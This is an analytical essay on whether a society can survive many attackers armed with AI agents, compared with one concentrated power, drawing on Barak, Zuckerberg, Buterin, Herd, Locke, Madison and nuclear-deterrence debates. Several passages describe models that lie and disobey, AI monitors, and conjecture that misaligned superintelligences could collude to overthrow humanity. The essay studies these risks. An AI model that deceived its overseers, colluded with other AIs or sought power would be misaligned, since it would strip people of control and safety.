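# Can a Society Withstand Many Bad Actors Armed with AI Agents?

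## What is the claim, and what would a robust society be?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. Most people who run agents use them for ordinary work. Bad actors can run them too. These are people, groups or states that intend serious harm or an illegitimate seizure of power. Some writers on AI policy worry most about concentrated power, meaning one person, group, state or AI able to override everyone else. Others worry most about the number of people who could do great damage once capable agents are cheap and common. Their disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on the factual question of how many attackers with AI agents a society could survive.

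### Two worlds

A world is unipolar when one power can override all the rest, and multipolar when it has several powers and none of them can.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes an example of the unipolar kind in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A government staffs its tax office with AI systems and orders them to go after its political opponents. The AI systems don't leak the order, report it or resign, as human officials might, and the government no longer needs those officials.

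A town hospital in a world where everyone has agents illustrates the multipolar kind. On Monday a fraud gang's agents try to break into the payroll system while a foreign state's agents probe the backup power supply. On Thursday a dismissed employee's agents flood the switchboard with fake calls. The hospital's own agents install security updates and watch the network day and night, a service that Barak expects even small organisations to be able to afford. None of the attackers can take over the town, but they will all attack again the following week.

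Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, puts the comparison at its plainest in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). If one person alone had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, Zuckerberg writes, hardly any computer system would be likely to keep that person out, and everyone else would be far more exposed than they are now. If everyone had one, every system would become more secure than today, because the same AI would help to harden all of them. (Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field; this example needs it in only one.)

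### Three claims

Zuckerberg's example runs two thoughts together. One is that a world of many armed rivals beats a world with a single armed ruler. The other, that everyone would end up safer than they are now, is much stronger, and the example offers no measurement in support of it. Three claims need separate arguments:

1. Many rival bad actors with AI agents would do less harm than one concentrated power.
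2. People could make a society robust against many such actors.
3. Society is already robust enough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society can bear at most 100,000 deaths from deliberate attacks over ten years. Suppose also that in that time many rival attackers would kill 50 million people, even against the best possible defences, and a single tyrant would kill 200 million. The attackers would do less harm than the tyrant, but the society would not be robust and could not become so. Someone forced to choose between these two worlds should choose the one with many attackers, but would do better to look hard for a third arrangement.

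A society can also be robust even if a single ruler would be less deadly than many attackers. For example, a lenient ruler might cause 10,000 deaths, while good defences might limit deaths from the attackers to 80,000. So even a good argument that concentrated power is terrible doesn't establish whether a society can survive many attackers.

The comparison also depends heavily on guesses about the ruler. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the ruler's reign kills a billion people and a 95 per cent chance that it kills almost nobody. The expected toll is 50 million, the same as from the many attackers in the first example. The ruler looks better at 4 per cent and worse at 6 per cent, and nobody can estimate such a chance to within a percentage point. Also, not everyone measures harm by deaths alone. Barak would not call a future under a small unelected group good even if people were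 materially well off. A reader who agrees will accept a good deal more damage from attackers before preferring the ruler.

Zuckerberg does not think society is ready. Meta proposes that the leading AI companies lend engineers to the government to harden critical infrastructure, and that they give officials unfinished versions of new models so that the officials can find and repair weaknesses before release. Both proposals imply that current defences are insufficient.

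### A definition that someone could test

A society is robust if it keeps its losses below a stated limit against a stated number and strength of attackers. That is only a form of words until someone fills in five quantities: the limit on losses (L), the number of attackers (n), the capability of each (c), how many of them strike at once (s), and the period (T). Since no defence is certain, a sixth number has to say how much risk of failure is acceptable (p). The test is then:

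P(losses over T exceed L, given n, c and s) ≤ p

A claim in this form might be that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, attacks by up to 1,000 groups will kill fewer than 100,000 people over ten years, even if 100 of the groups strike in the same week. The claim would assume that each group has a million dollars and the best open-weight model. It includes specific numbers so that people can dispute each one.

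An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped write, explains that bad actors can retrain such a model to remove its safety protections and that the developer cannot recall it. The best open-weight model therefore sets a minimum for c, however far it trails the best closed model.

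The test should treat simultaneity as a separate condition because defenders share resources. Suppose twelve hospitals share one emergency team that needs three weeks to rebuild a hospital's computers. If attackers cripple one hospital a month, the team always finishes before the next attack. If they cripple all twelve in the same week, the last hospital waits 33 weeks before the team starts work on it. The number of attacks, the attackers' skill and the year are the same in both cases.

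Capability means little unless the claim also states what the defenders have. In a 2024 essay that Time covered, Zuckerberg argued that governments and institutions with more computing power would be able to check bad actors with less, so long as everyone had similar generations of models. Barak makes a similar argument, provided that good actors have more computing power than bad ones and use it wisely. Both arguments rely on large defenders who are better equipped than the attackers. But Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

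The cost of passing the test depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel an attacker's spending. If a $1,000 attack forces its targets to spend $10,000, the balance favours offence. The balance can differ between fields. Barak thinks cybersecurity probably favours the defender and is much less sure about biological weapons. A society must pass the test in every field where failure would be enough on its own to breach the limit on losses.

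### Prevent, block, absorb, recover

Defences can act at four points, as a burglary illustrates. The police prevent the attack if they arrest the burglar before the next job, or if the prospect of arrest deters the burglar. A bolt blocks the attack if it holds. If the bolt gives way, the household absorbs the attack if the jewellery is in a bank and the family can still sleep in the house that night. The household recovers when the insurer pays and a glazier replaces the window.

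These defences fail in different ways as the number of burglars grows. An arrest protects every house in the street, including the unlocked ones, but requires someone with the authority to watch and detain people. A bolt protects only one house, but it works without anyone knowing who is outside. Insurance works only if most houses aren't burgled in the same month. Recovery helps little when someone is killed, so defence against lethal attacks relies almost entirely on prevention and blocking.

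People disagree about how much to focus on protecting potential victims rather than stopping attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that defend people without centralising power, a programme called d/acc. He says society should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is preferable where it is possible, but points out that it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could fit the whole population with body armour.

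The murder example is a good one, but it applies less well to much more destructive attacks. The police mostly catch murderers after somebody has died, and a society can tolerate that because one murderer seldom kills many people. If a single attack could exceed the whole limit on losses, the police would have to find the attacker beforehand, which requires far more surveillance than policing ordinary murder.

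Bengio and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly, to cover resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Resisting includes both prevention and blocking. Their examples for cyberattacks include a second login check to keep intruders out, networks split into sections so that an infection stays in one of them, and offline backups from which to rebuild. In the narrower sense, which keeps the terms distinct, resilience is the part of robustness that involves absorbing damage and recovering from it.

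They also show that recovery in one system can depend on recovery in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but airline staff could not get to work by road or rail, so flight delays continued. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to apply such measures to AI-related harms "uneven and largely untested". This doesn't show that society would fail to withstand those harms, but any claim that it would withstand them is a guess.

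### Whose intentions count

So far, we have assumed that bad actors are human and that their agents obey them. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, which greatly affects n. If agents obey, n is the number of people with bad intentions, and the law can deter or arrest them. But n may include every running copy of a faulty model, even those that guard the hospital, if agents act badly on their own.

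Barak thinks today's models are misaligned only in limited ways. They cut corners, disobey instructions and sometimes lie, but their failures stay close to the task. They generally do not pretend to do one job while pursuing another. If so, defenders can set one AI to watch another without much fear that the two will collude. Barak does not rule out that this will change as models grow more capable.

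If it did change, rivalry might stop protecting anyone. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's comments, Lukas Finnveden suggests that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another participant answers that one of them might gain more by siding with humans against the others. Thane Ruthenis objects that humans could not verify or enforce such a bargain. All of this is conjecture, and it concerns misaligned AIs rather than a thousand criminals whose AIs obey them. Kokotajlo thinks the world might tolerate misalignment in weaker AIs, but not in the most powerful ones.

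### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI models by the longest tasks they can complete, where a task's length is the time human testers need for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

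The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

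This probably helps attackers in some ways and hinders them in others. An agent can check at once whether a break-in has worked, so agents should be good at breaking in. But choosing the most important target, or keeping a plot secret for a year, takes judgment.

### The line at self-improvement

Several writers change their conclusions when they turn from agents like these to systems that could invent new weapons or carry out recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. This is because the test treats c as a stated ceiling for the whole period, and an attacker whose AI keeps improving itself will not stay under it. New weapons are a problem for blocking in particular, because it is hard to block an attack that nobody knows is possible.

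Current systems seem to fall short of the threshold, though perhaps not by much. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, a leading model, could fully automate AI research. But AI already speeds up that research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings from inside Anthropic that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speedup.

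Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the evidence as showing that the company has already crossed it. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

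Barak would keep giving the public wide access even to models with critical capabilities in hacking or virology, as long as they had strong safeguards and monitoring. Zuckerberg's position has been less settled. Fortune (2025) reported that he had acknowledged on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make open release of models unsafe. In Meta's 2026 essay he favours open release, but concedes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined.

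An AI with a share x of the world's computing power, used 100 times as efficiently as everyone else's, outweighs the rest combined when 100x is greater than 1 − x. This happens once x passes 1/101, or just under 1 per cent, and the multipolar world then becomes unipolar. Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that companies such as Meta will build enough computing power to compete while committing most of it to ordinary people's goals. Giving everyone an agent does not bring about either outcome, because both depend on what a few very large companies do.

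## Why might many rival bad actors be less dangerous than one concentrated power?

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. The commander has 100,000 times the force of any one man, and nobody can be sure that he means any better than other men do.

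Writers who prefer a world of many rivals with AI make much the same argument. At full strength, it goes like this:

1. An actor can do only as much harm as its resources allow, and among many rivals each actor has a small share of the total.
2. An actor that tries to take over the rest threatens all its rivals, which gives them a reason to stop it.
3. An actor that expects to win only part of what it wants, and to suffer for trying, will often decide not to attack.
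4. When one actor goes bad or one defence breaks, only the people within its reach suffer.
5. As long as somebody remains free to resist, people can expose errors and undo them.
6. None of this holds under a power that can override everyone. One cruel decision or one honest mistake then reaches the whole world, and it may be permanent.
7. Nobody can guarantee that such a power will end up in good hands, or stay in them.

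So many rival bad actors would probably do less harm than one concentrated power.

### Who makes the argument

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, uses history to argue against concentrating power. He contrasts a "Singleton" world, where the most trustworthy people build one ultra-powerful AI before anyone else, with a "Plural" world, where almost everyone has a powerful AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world. But he thinks plural societies have done the most for people's welfare and freedom, while over-concentration of power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to concentrate AI. One reader objected by comparing the plural world to one with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

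The historical record is more mixed than Naam suggests. The famine of China's Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people around 1960, supports him well, because officials reported harvests that didn't exist and few people dared to contradict them. But the First World War, which killed more than 15 million people, began in a Europe of several great powers, none of which could override the rest. The plural societies Naam admires also had police and courts, and they distributed votes, wealth and free speech much more evenly than weapons.

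In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, argues that people compete fiercely for a position of supreme power, and that ruthless people tend to win. An organisation with the only advanced AI would also be one big target for thieves and blackmailers, and would probably put less effort into testing its AI for deception than many rivals would together. Rivals with nuclear weapons may attack first if they believe that somebody is about to take over. Duettmann also lists the dangers of many actors, including cheap biological and cyber weapons, and concludes only that a multipolar world might be the lesser evil.

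The premise about staying free to resist comes mainly from Vitalik Buterin. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Old empires could be brutal, but their rulers depended on distant officials and could watch only so many people, so opponents usually found somewhere to hide and regroup. AI could remove the limit on how many people a ruler can watch. Buterin fears that an elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could then control a whole country permanently. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he says Russian police already let protests go ahead, identify the participants with facial recognition, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or months later.

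### What dividing power changes

Suppose ten towns each have their own ruler, and each ruler has a 10 per cent chance of turning murderous. On average, one town suffers. If a single ruler with the same 10 per cent chance governs all ten towns instead, all ten suffer a tenth of the time. That is again one town on average, so dividing power hasn't lowered the expected harm.

Suppose any ruler has a one in ten chance of turning murderous. If one ruler controls ten towns, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten. If each town has its own ruler, and the rulers turn murderous independently, that chance falls to one in ten billion. This matters a great deal to anyone who thinks losing all ten towns is much more than ten times as bad as losing one, since no one would be left to rebuild.

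Division alone does not lower the average. It could do so if people can flee from the bad town to the good ones, or if the neighbours step in. It could also help that a contest to rule all ten towns may attract worse candidates than a contest to rule one, as Duettmann's point about ruthless people suggests. But the example assumes that a murderous ruler can hurt only his own town. If any of the ten rulers could poison a river that all the towns drink from, dividing power would make everyone less safe.

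In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a WIRED essay, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin would rely on other AIs to step in once AIs act too fast for people to follow. He notes that societies already set lawyer against lawyer and company against company. He proposes that every powerful AI have a registered identity and keep a small core program, a "Soul Kernel", in a specific piece of hardware. Customers and rival AIs could query that hardware to check which AI they were dealing with, and would refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. AIs would earn rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, for reporting one another's misdeeds.

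Brin wants these AIs to be roughly equal in strength. The scheme would struggle otherwise, because a weak AI that reports a much stronger one may not survive to collect its reward. In a blog summary of his 2026 book, Brin (2026) adds formal arenas where AIs would dispute one another's claims. But someone has to keep the register, judge the disputes and give out the rewards, so Brin is describing rivalry within a set of rules. He says he doesn't know whether the scheme would work, but he believes nothing else could.

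### Rivals with and without a government

James Madison worried about factions, meaning groups of citizens whose shared passion or interest goes against other people's rights or the common good. In *Federalist* 10 (1787), which defends the proposed US constitution, he favours a large republic because it will contain more factions. With more factions, a majority is less likely to share a motive to oppress everyone else, and a majority that does share one will find it harder to act together.

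That argument is about majorities. Madison expected everyone else to outvote a faction with only minority support, though he conceded that it might still "convulse the society". A gang that attacks hospitals is a minority faction, and it doesn't need anyone's vote. In *Federalist* 51 (1788), Madison sets ambitious officials against one another inside a government, but he says that the government must first be able to control the governed. So his many factions are safe only once somebody has stopped them from using force.

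In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described life without a government strong enough to keep the peace. He wrote that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so everyone is a danger to everyone else. People attack out of fear as well as greed, because waiting lets the other side strike first. Nobody plants a field that somebody else will harvest. Hobbes concluded that people should accept almost any ruler who can keep the peace. Locke objected that such a ruler could be more dangerous than the neighbors people feared, and compared their choice to guarding against polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

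Game theory can make Hobbes's point about fear precise. Suppose two rivals each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by striking whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both strike and end up with 1. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue that current law puts humans and AIs in this position, with each side driven to disempower or destroy the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property so that both sides would have more to gain from peace. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6, a rival that expected the other to hold back would hold back too. But a rival that expected an attack would still strike, so peace would also require trust.

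The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why people might prefer a single robber. Suppose a farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain, using seed and labour worth 40 sacks, and each passing band of robbers takes half of what it finds. One band leaves 50 sacks, so planting is still worthwhile, but two bands leave only 25, so the farmer gives up and there is nothing to steal the next year. Either band could take less, but the other would take what it left.

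If one robber instead settles down, drives the others away and takes 55 sacks every year, the farmer keeps 45 and goes on planting. In ten years the settled bandit collects 550 sacks, whereas the two roving bands got a one-time total of 75. He will even spend grain on improvements. If he takes 55 per cent of the harvest and spends 10 sacks a year on a ditch that adds 30 to it, he gets 16.5 sacks in return. Olson's real example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed the people under him but also defeated a large army of roving bandits. Most of those people apparently preferred him to the bandits.

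Extortion gangs with AI agents resemble roving bandits. A hospital that pays one gang gets no protection from the next, and no gang gains by sparing a hospital if another will take all its money anyway. Rivalry between the gangs makes things worse for the hospital. This is probably the most serious objection to the idea that rivals check one another, since it applies to ordinary criminals who want only money.

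But the settled bandit behaves tolerably only because he needs the farmer. If machines could farm the valley without any people and produce 1,000 sacks, the farmer's 55 would hardly matter to him, and he might prefer the farmer's land. A ruler whose AI systems do all the work and fighting would be in that position. Olson also warned that a ruler who expects to lose power soon will plunder like a roving bandit. He thought a democratic majority would usually take less than an autocrat, because its members also earn their living in the economy they tax.

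A dominant power does not always bother to hunt bandits. The historian Bret Devereaux notes in *Fireside Friday, February 4, 2022* that piracy became a big problem in the Mediterranean late in the second century BC, mostly because Rome had spent the previous hundred years removing every other navy. Those rival navies had also kept pirates down. People on the coast then lived with both a single dominant power and many pirates, until Rome dealt with the pirates in 67 BC by giving one general, Pompey, an extraordinary command over the whole sea.

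### Buterin's condition

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) accepts much of Hobbes's argument. He writes that decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by "rule by the strongest". Mountains helped Switzerland keep a government that devolves much of its power to the cantons. Political life was far harsher on the open Eurasian steppe, where invasion was easy.

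His programme, d/acc, tries to make defence easier everywhere, as mountains do for the people who live among them. It covers physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and the spread of reliable information. One aim is a vaccine that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions, without depending on a central authority.

Buterin thinks the doctrine fails if any of its three parts is missing. If people spread power without strengthening defence, they get either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never steps down. If they strengthen defence by putting somebody in charge, that authority may itself become the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If they try to stop technical progress, whoever cheats most gets ahead. The defences he wants also differ from medieval castles,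 which protected the lords who owned them.

Buterin's case for many rivals over one power depends on what weapons the rivals have. He is openly doubtful about what he calls polytheistic AI, in which lots of people and companies develop AIs and none pulls far ahead. He has some experience of trying to keep a balance like this on the Ethereum network, which runs more safely if no single program controls most of it. Its community cut the most popular program's share of the network from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but that took deliberate, coordinated effort, and Buterin doubts that anyone could do the same with superintelligent AIs.

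Buterin's reason is that a lead may grow. If one AI has a capability of 1.1 and its rival 1.0, and both double every year, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. But suppose more capable AIs improve proportionally faster, so that an AI with capability x grows at a rate of 0.1x² a year. An AI that starts at x₀ then reaches x₀/(1 − 0.1x₀t) after t years. After nine years the leader has reached 110 and its rival 10. These numbers are invented, but they show that two nearly equal rivals can become very unequal although neither does anything unusual. Even a stable balance between superintelligent AIs wouldn't satisfy Buterin, because he suspects that humans would live as pets.

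### Do more nuclear states make peace?

Nuclear weapons are the nearest thing to a real test of whether armed rivals hold each other back. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear-armed states do restrain one another. A state needs only a few surviving warheads to ruin an attacker's cities, so even a weak state can deter a strong one. Leaders who might lose everything become careful. He thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared".

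Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that large organisations look after nuclear weapons, whereas Waltz was treating each state as one sensible person. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before it has built its own bomb, and may neglect to hide or protect their missiles well enough for any to survive a first strike. These organisations also have accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear on the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped the planes by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

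No nuclear state has ever used a nuclear weapon against another, which supports Waltz, though about 80 years with few such states is a small sample. India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. The war stayed small, which fits Waltz's view, but Sagan's side can argue that having the bomb encouraged Pakistan to send its troops across the Line of Control.

Little of Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons applies to thousands of people with AI agents. He was writing about governments, which have cities to lose and usually know who has fired at them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. He also wanted the weapons to spread slowly so that new owners and their neighbours would have time to adjust, whereas a developer can publish an open-weight model in an afternoon. His argument still applies to some extent to large states that use AI against each other.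 Sagan's worries apply more widely, because a company or an army that runs a million agents will also have faulty alarms, and fewer people in a position to stop a mistaken response.

### Bad actors whom rivals cannot restrain

A simple calculation shows how having many rivals can remove the motive to attack. Suppose ten equal powers each hold one share of the world, and one of them could try to conquer the other nine in turn. It has a 75 per cent chance of beating each, and would lose everything if defeated once. Its chance of winning all nine fights is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5 per cent. A 7.5 per cent chance of holding all ten shares is worth three quarters of a share, which is less than it already has, so it doesn't attack. With only one rival to beat, an attack would be worth 1.5 shares. The example overstates the deterrent effect of having many rivals, because in practice each conquest would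 make the conqueror stronger.

The same power might instead want only to wreck things, count one ruined rival as a success, and not care what happens to itself afterwards. If it strikes all nine rivals at once, with the same 75 per cent chance against each, it is practically certain to ruin at least one. Extra rivals help it by adding targets, whereas they hindered the would-be conqueror, which had to win every fight.

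Attackers nobody can identify are also hard to deter. Buterin points out that an artificial plague, unlike a nuclear attack, might never be traceable to whoever released it. Brin's scheme depends on every powerful AI having a name and an address, a requirement criminals are unlikely to comply with. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, Brin says he thinks the limits on genetic engineering that biologists agreed to at Asilomar, California, in 1975 worked because the important players were few, mature and known to one another.

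So the premises about rivals stopping and deterring one another hold best for actors who want to rule. Those are the actors who would create a concentrated power, so a multipolar world's resistance to them counts in its favour. Against someone who wants to kill at random or steal anonymously, a society has to rely mostly on the premise that no single actor has the means to do much harm. Whether that is true depends on the weapons available, not on rivalry.

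### When rivals join forces

Rivals can also decide that they have more to gain from a common victim than from each other. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, partly to keep any one of them from gaining too much on the others. Poland ceased to exist as a state, even though the balance of power protected the three empires from one another reasonably well.

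Lukas Finnveden similarly suggests that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate against humanity and split the proceeds. Madison thought that large numbers would make such plots difficult, because people who shared a bad motive would have trouble finding one another and acting together. AIs may have less trouble. Duettmann describes research by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code, and so check in advance whether the other will keep its side of a bargain. She hopes this will help people make agreements they can't make now, but it could equally help AIs conspire.

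Brin proposes paying informers, which may work better against larger conspiracies. Suppose two AIs plan to take everything humans own and split it equally. If the plot is sure to succeed, humans would have to offer one of them more than half of everything to turn it. With 100 conspirators, each stands to gain only 1 per cent, so humans could offer much less. Madison also said that large numbers help, though for a different reason. But an AI has little reason to inform if it doubts that humans will be willing or able to pay. And 100 copies of one model may not act as separate conspirators if they all have the same goal and don't mind which of them gets the prize.

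### Would secure power improve its holder?

Most of the writers so far assume that unlimited power in one person's hands would go badly. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, disputes this in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Herd believes that nearly everyone wishes other people more good than ill. In his view, rulers have mostly done terrible things because they feared losing power (which could mean death for them and their families), wanted wealth they could get only by exploiting their subjects, and were badly informed. A Soviet regional chief once promised Khrushchev to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals in the attempt that he crippled production for years.

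A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow him, he could make everyone else rich without noticing the cost, and his AI would tell him, if he asked, whether his critics had a point. Herd expects such a ruler to become kinder over decades or centuries of safety and honest advice, and puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. Herd thinks history is a poor guide here because no ruler has ever had truly secure power.

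Herd thinks that spreading today's open-weight models widely probably makes the world safer. He prefers a single ruler only once AI can invent new weapons or build better AI, because he doubts that defences could keep up at that point. Even then, he would rather slow down than face the choice. He also admits that contests for power favour bad people, that a ruler might order the AI to flatter him, and that a truly cruel person might never improve.

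The essay grew out of a debate with a pseudonymous co-author, cousin_it, who thinks that subjects generally fare worse the less they can hold their ruler to account. King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly. This is better evidence than most in the debate because the ruler's character is the same in both cases. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to rob anyone. But cousin_it points out that such a ruler wouldn't need anyone's work either, and the early United States didn't spare Native Americans just because it had no use for their labour. Herd can answer that the settlers wanted land, which the ruler could find elsewhere in the galaxy. Even so, a generous ruler might impose his religion or ideology on everyone, or design new creatures that he likes better than people.

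The two also disagree about the honest adviser. cousin_it says rulers have always wanted yes-men and will choose AI that behaves like one. He cites as an example the US government's recent demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. cousin_it seems to have the stronger argument here, because Herd's ruler improves partly by hearing unwelcome truths, and he can stop listening whenever he likes.

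cousin_it argues that spreading power to the people it affects has usually gone well, and notes that the great famines of British India stopped after independence. This is good evidence for elections and a free press, which make it politically risky for a government to let people starve. It is weaker evidence about a world of armed rivals, because independent India didn't give its voters military power of their own.

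Neither side has much direct evidence. Herd describes the psychological support for his view as indirect, and says that everything he knows about late Russian serfdom, one of his historical cases, came from asking two AI models. By his own account, his odds are guesses. He puts the chance that the ruler turns out to be truly horrible at 1 to 10 per cent. That range is too wide to settle the matter. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, the choice between one ruler and many attackers depended on whether that chance was above or below 5 per cent.

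Choosing many rivals also leaves people able to change their minds. If they found that their defences were failing, they could still hand power to a single ruler, provided enough of them had survived, whereas people who chose the ruler and regretted it could not take the power back.

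## Why do critics say that robustness is assumed rather than shown?

People who choose a world of many rivals can change their minds only if enough of them survive it. Seth Herd thinks that optimists take this survival for granted. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he asks them how exactly spreading powerful AI would produce stability, rather than a struggle that the most vicious people or the most repressive states would win. The answers he has seen rest on intuition, he says. With its steps written out, his argument is roughly this:

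1. The main reason to expect a world of many rivals with AI to go well is that societies with divided power have mostly gone well.
2. No earlier kind of power let its holder quickly create new kinds of power, but sufficiently advanced AI would.
3. A society full of such AIs would have to defend itself in every field where one successful attack could ruin it, including fields that nobody has invented yet.
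4. Nobody has shown that defence would win in all of them.
5. Where defence loses, the first to attack may win outright, which favours whoever has the fewest scruples.

So nobody has shown that such a society would survive. This could be true even if people could build a robust society. Herd also believes the stronger claim that a world like this probably wouldn't last. That claim is true only if defence would actually fail somewhere.

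### What history can show

Herd says that advanced AI is "more like a gun that can turn into a nuke". A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, so someone who owns one rifle in a town of a thousand rifles will have the same share of the town's firepower next year. But an AI that can design better AI, or a new weapon, may increase its owner's share of power. Like Buterin, Herd adds that past rulers needed the people they governed and could not watch them closely.

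Optimists point out that societies mostly allow new inventions and deal with problems as they come up. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, agrees that this has worked for thousands of technologies, with a few hard exceptions such as leaded petrol. But it works only if dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and experts can be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

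Herd's debating partner, cousin_it, replies that defenders improve too. In their published debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one…* (2026), he calls the ability to threaten the whole world "a moving target", because if someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can work on a cure in another basement. He also denies that small groups have been getting closer to weapons of mass destruction. He argues that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons, and that such countries could always kill on a vast scale, as the Mongols did.

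Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reads the same history differently. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining that threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now plausibly made world-changing destruction possible for much smaller groups. He attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons to a shortage of fissile material, which the nuclear states guard fairly well. If he is right, cousin_it's best example, nuclear weapons, is reassuring only about weapons that need a scarce ingredient.

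### Every field at once

Defenders usually rely on layers. If three independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But the overall risk rises with the number of fields that must be defended. Suppose there are ten independent fields in which a single defeat would be ruinous, and each defence has a 95 per cent chance of holding for ten years. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each defence would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of holding. The real fields may not be independent, though. If one very good defensive AI protected all ten, the defences would tend to hold or fail together, and the overall chance would be closer to 95 per cent.

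Existential Risks Observatory's *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls a version of this the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take over, strong defences elsewhere don't help. This is true almost by definition, so the question is whether any such field exists. The group admits that its estimates for particular fields are speculative, and it concludes that the overall balance is uncertain.

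People who have argued with Herd are divided on this. One commenter on his debate with cousin_it thinks spreading advanced technology is a bet that defence will beat every weapon small groups ever obtain. Another reader, replying to an earlier Herd essay, thinks biotechnology may heavily favour attackers but doubts that other fields do. cousin_it concedes that somebody might one day invent a basement machine that could destroy the world, but hopes stronger AIs elsewhere would think of it first and find a way to prevent it.

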